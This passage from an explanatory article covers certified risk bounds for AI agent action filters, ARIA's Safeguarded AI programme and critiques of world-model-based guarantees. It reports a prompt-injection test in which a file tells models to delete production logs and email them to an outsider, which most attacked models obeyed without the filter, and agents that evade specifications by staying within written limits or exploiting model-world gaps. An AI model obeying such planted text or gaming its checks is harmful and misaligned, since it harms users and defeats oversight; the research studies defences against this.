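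An engineer must also list every possible result of each call, but not the probabilities, which the software estimates from the first n logged results for each pair of state and action. Baheri and Wei require n to be fixed before anyone looks at the logs, because how often the agent tried an action may depend on how earlier attempts turned out. If the logs contain fewer than n results for a pair, the method assumes nothing about the probabilities for that pair.

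For the other pairs, the true probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of possible results, R is the number of pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that any of these limits is wrong. The total adds up the differences for all k results, so the probability of any one result can be off by at most β/2.

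Suppose a payment call pays either once or, after a dropped connection, twice, and a double payment counts as permanent harm. The logs contain 4,000 calls and no double payments. With R = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.058, so the true chance of a double payment could still be as high as 2.9% per call. Over ten calls, the bound is about 25%. To bring the ten-call bound down to 1%, the company would need about 3.3 million logged calls without a double payment. If the engineer had left "pays twice" off the list of possible results, the calculation would have given a worthless bound of 0.

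To calculate the bound for a whole task, let V₀(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a state that is neither unsafe nor halted, Vₖ(s) is the largest possible value of

Σ q(s′) × Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum covers every action that the filter permits and every set of probabilities q that the logs have not ruled out. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted choice and that the environment is as dangerous as the data allow.

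After T rounds, this gives a bound on the probability of harm within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the bound holds for every agent that respects the filter, including one that remembers the whole transcript or tries to do damage. A company can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation. If the bound is too high, an algorithm removes permitted actions one at a time until it is low enough. In the worst case only HALT remains, which is safe but leaves the agent unable to do any useful work.

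### What the experiments tested

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a grid of 49 cells with a forbidden block in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. Moves went wrong 16% of the time, and each task lasted 16 steps. The method used logs of 12,000 tasks to build a filter, and certified that its risk was at most 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the experiment with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit. However, the filter built from the 12,000 tasks was cautious and forbade about half of the available moves.

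They then built a file-system sandbox in which an agent could do harm, for example by deleting production files before getting confirmation. The logs came from a well-behaved agent that never came close to doing harm. A simpler method treated the frequencies in these logs as exact, so it gave the unseen hazards a probability of 0, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. Under this method, an adversarial agent did harm every time. The robust method blocked unfamiliar actions that could lead to harm, which were only 4.2% of the total, and the adversary never succeeded.

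The same filter worked with three small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, although the logs came from a scripted agent. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. Without the filter, the largest model obeyed in 31 of 39 attacks when it always chose its most likely reply. With the filter, none of the 1,050 tasks in the experiment ended in harm, and that model completed as many tasks as before. Another model completed 38.7% of its tasks instead of 3.3%, because when the filter refused a call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

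It is harder to establish that the recorded facts are sufficient. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one once the current state and action were known. They found no sign that it did when they used the original facts. When they deleted the fact recording confirmation, the test detected such a dependence in four of the seven cases with enough data. This kind of test can reveal missing facts, but it cannot show that the record is complete, because the next state may depend on something further back or on a situation absent from the logs. If earlier history can change the probabilities by a total of at most η, the bound increases by at most Tη/2 over T steps. For ten steps and η = 0.01, that is five percentage points, but someone still has to justify the value of η.

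### How a bound differs from a proof of unreachability

A certified risk of 7.2% allows harm in 72 out of every 1,000 tasks. Even a risk of 0.1% per task gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful outcome in 1,000 independent tasks. The bound also covers only a fixed number of steps and usually rises as that number grows. An inductive invariant proves that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, however many steps it takes.

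The guarantee involves two probabilities. The 95% confidence accounts for the chance that the logs are unrepresentative, and the 7.2% concerns what happens during a task. More data can reduce uncertainty about the environment but not the environment's own randomness.

In many environments, though, unsafe states are reachable, so no proof can rule them out. If random gusts of hot air could raise the room's temperature by any amount, however rarely, some run would exceed 30 °C. A bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state can still be useful.

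The calculation gives a bound of exactly 0 only if no permitted chain of listed results leads to an unsafe state within T steps, because otherwise some probabilities that fit the logs would make the risk positive. A bound of 0 therefore doesn't depend on the observed frequencies, and it matches a model checker's result for runs of up to T steps. If T is at least the number of states in the finite model, the bound covers runs of every length, since a shortest path to an unsafe state never repeats a state. The bound still depends on the list of possible results and on the facts that define the states.

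### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general three-part framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A *world model* describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in that model. In the heater example, these are the equation for the temperature, the limit of 30 °C and the check of the barrier conditions. The specification can also set a maximum probability of harm, as Baheri and Wei do, so the framework doesn't always require proof that harm is impossible.

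Dalrymple took up the idea as the first director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme's original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" built from the three parts would check the AI's output before anyone used it. ARIA hoped the demonstration would help build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

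ARIA has since cancelled a competition for £18 million of machine-learning research. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without a dedicated team. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current director, Nora Ammann, moves that money to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

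The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million and lists eight projects testing whether AI can make verified software practical on a larger scale. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. A further call is open, and its notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, describes eight-week rounds in which a separate team attacks each verified system. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, although the existing projects continue. It is also funding theoretical work on physical environments, including a project on certifying AI agents "in the world" led by Alessandro Abate, one of the LLM2Cert researchers.

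The programme, due to end in late 2027, has not yet demonstrated the original gatekeeper for a powerful AI acting in the physical world. Ammann still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics of the proposal argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols rather than to physical things. Engineers had formally verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this could not rule out a broken transistor or a bad landing. The objection is correct, and no result from 2025 or 2026 overcomes it. Cao and colleagues prove facts about equations, and Baheri and Wei's tests cannot establish their central assumption. Ordinary software has the same gap between model and physical system, as the unproved parts of PocketFlow's trusted base show. The gap is narrower for software because engineers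 design computers to behave like their digital models, while natural systems such as the weather are not designed to match a model. Even so, attackers can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading nearby cells, and no program-level model includes this effect.

Supporters of the approach replied that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. This also answers the problem of undecidability, since a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. There is good evidence for this approach in software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She adds that the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and she expects AI to change this.

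Some supporters went further and wrongly argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safety property that really holds has a proof. The theorem covers only what is true in *all* models of the axioms, and the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is a counterexample to their claim.

Another objection was that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body for years, and in 2022 researchers were still working on simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Supporters answered that a DNA synthesiser could instead refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority. Proving that the synthesiser refuses unsigned sequences is far more realistic, but it doesn't show that the signed ones are harmless. Similarly, the agent systems of 2026 can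 restrict who receives an email but cannot prove that its contents are honest. In LLM2Cert's benchmark, the largest systems that Cao and colleagues built themselves have ten dimensions, and the results don't suggest that anyone can model a body or a society in enough detail. ARIA attributes its move to cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress, not to failed attempts at physical modelling, so the move is weaker evidence against such modelling than it may seem.

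Critics also doubted that anyone could measure the present state of the world precisely enough. They pointed out that a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. This is a strong objection to plans that depend on detailed simulation. It matters less for barrier certificates, which need only a set of possible start states, such as all temperatures from 15 to 25 °C. Physicists use conserved quantities in a similar way. A pendulum's energy limits how high it can swing, even if nobody knows where it is now. Someone still has to find a barrier that holds despite the missing information, and a complex system may not have one that is simple enough to find.

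Language models now propose barriers, write Lean proofs about agent monitors and draft specifications. This partly contradicts critics who predicted that AI would help too late. They accepted that AI might soon write proofs, but expected little help with models and specifications until AI far surpassed human experts. People still have to examine the specifications that AI drafts, since the one for PocketFlow put no limit on which documents the agent could read. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and part of her programme aims to help people audit them.

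Specifications are also less reliable if the system under test is trying to get around them. Engineering rules keep bridges standing when the engineers want them to stand, but someone who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still failed. Five of the unsafe deletions in Koomullil's experiment got through by staying within the written limit. A proof that covers every possible action prevents such tricks inside the model, but the agent can still look for differences between the model and the world. Ammann therefore wants software to check, while a system runs, whether its observations still fit the model. In the heated room, if a thermometer outside read 22 °C rather than 15 °C, the software could switch control to a simpler backup.

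The last objection was that a proof about a machine doesn't show that you are using that machine. Ammann lists among the programme's open problems how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they rely on. A company that runs its own filter can inspect the code and control which version it installs. A customer who uses an AI service over the internet can check every line of the published proof and still not know what software the service is running.
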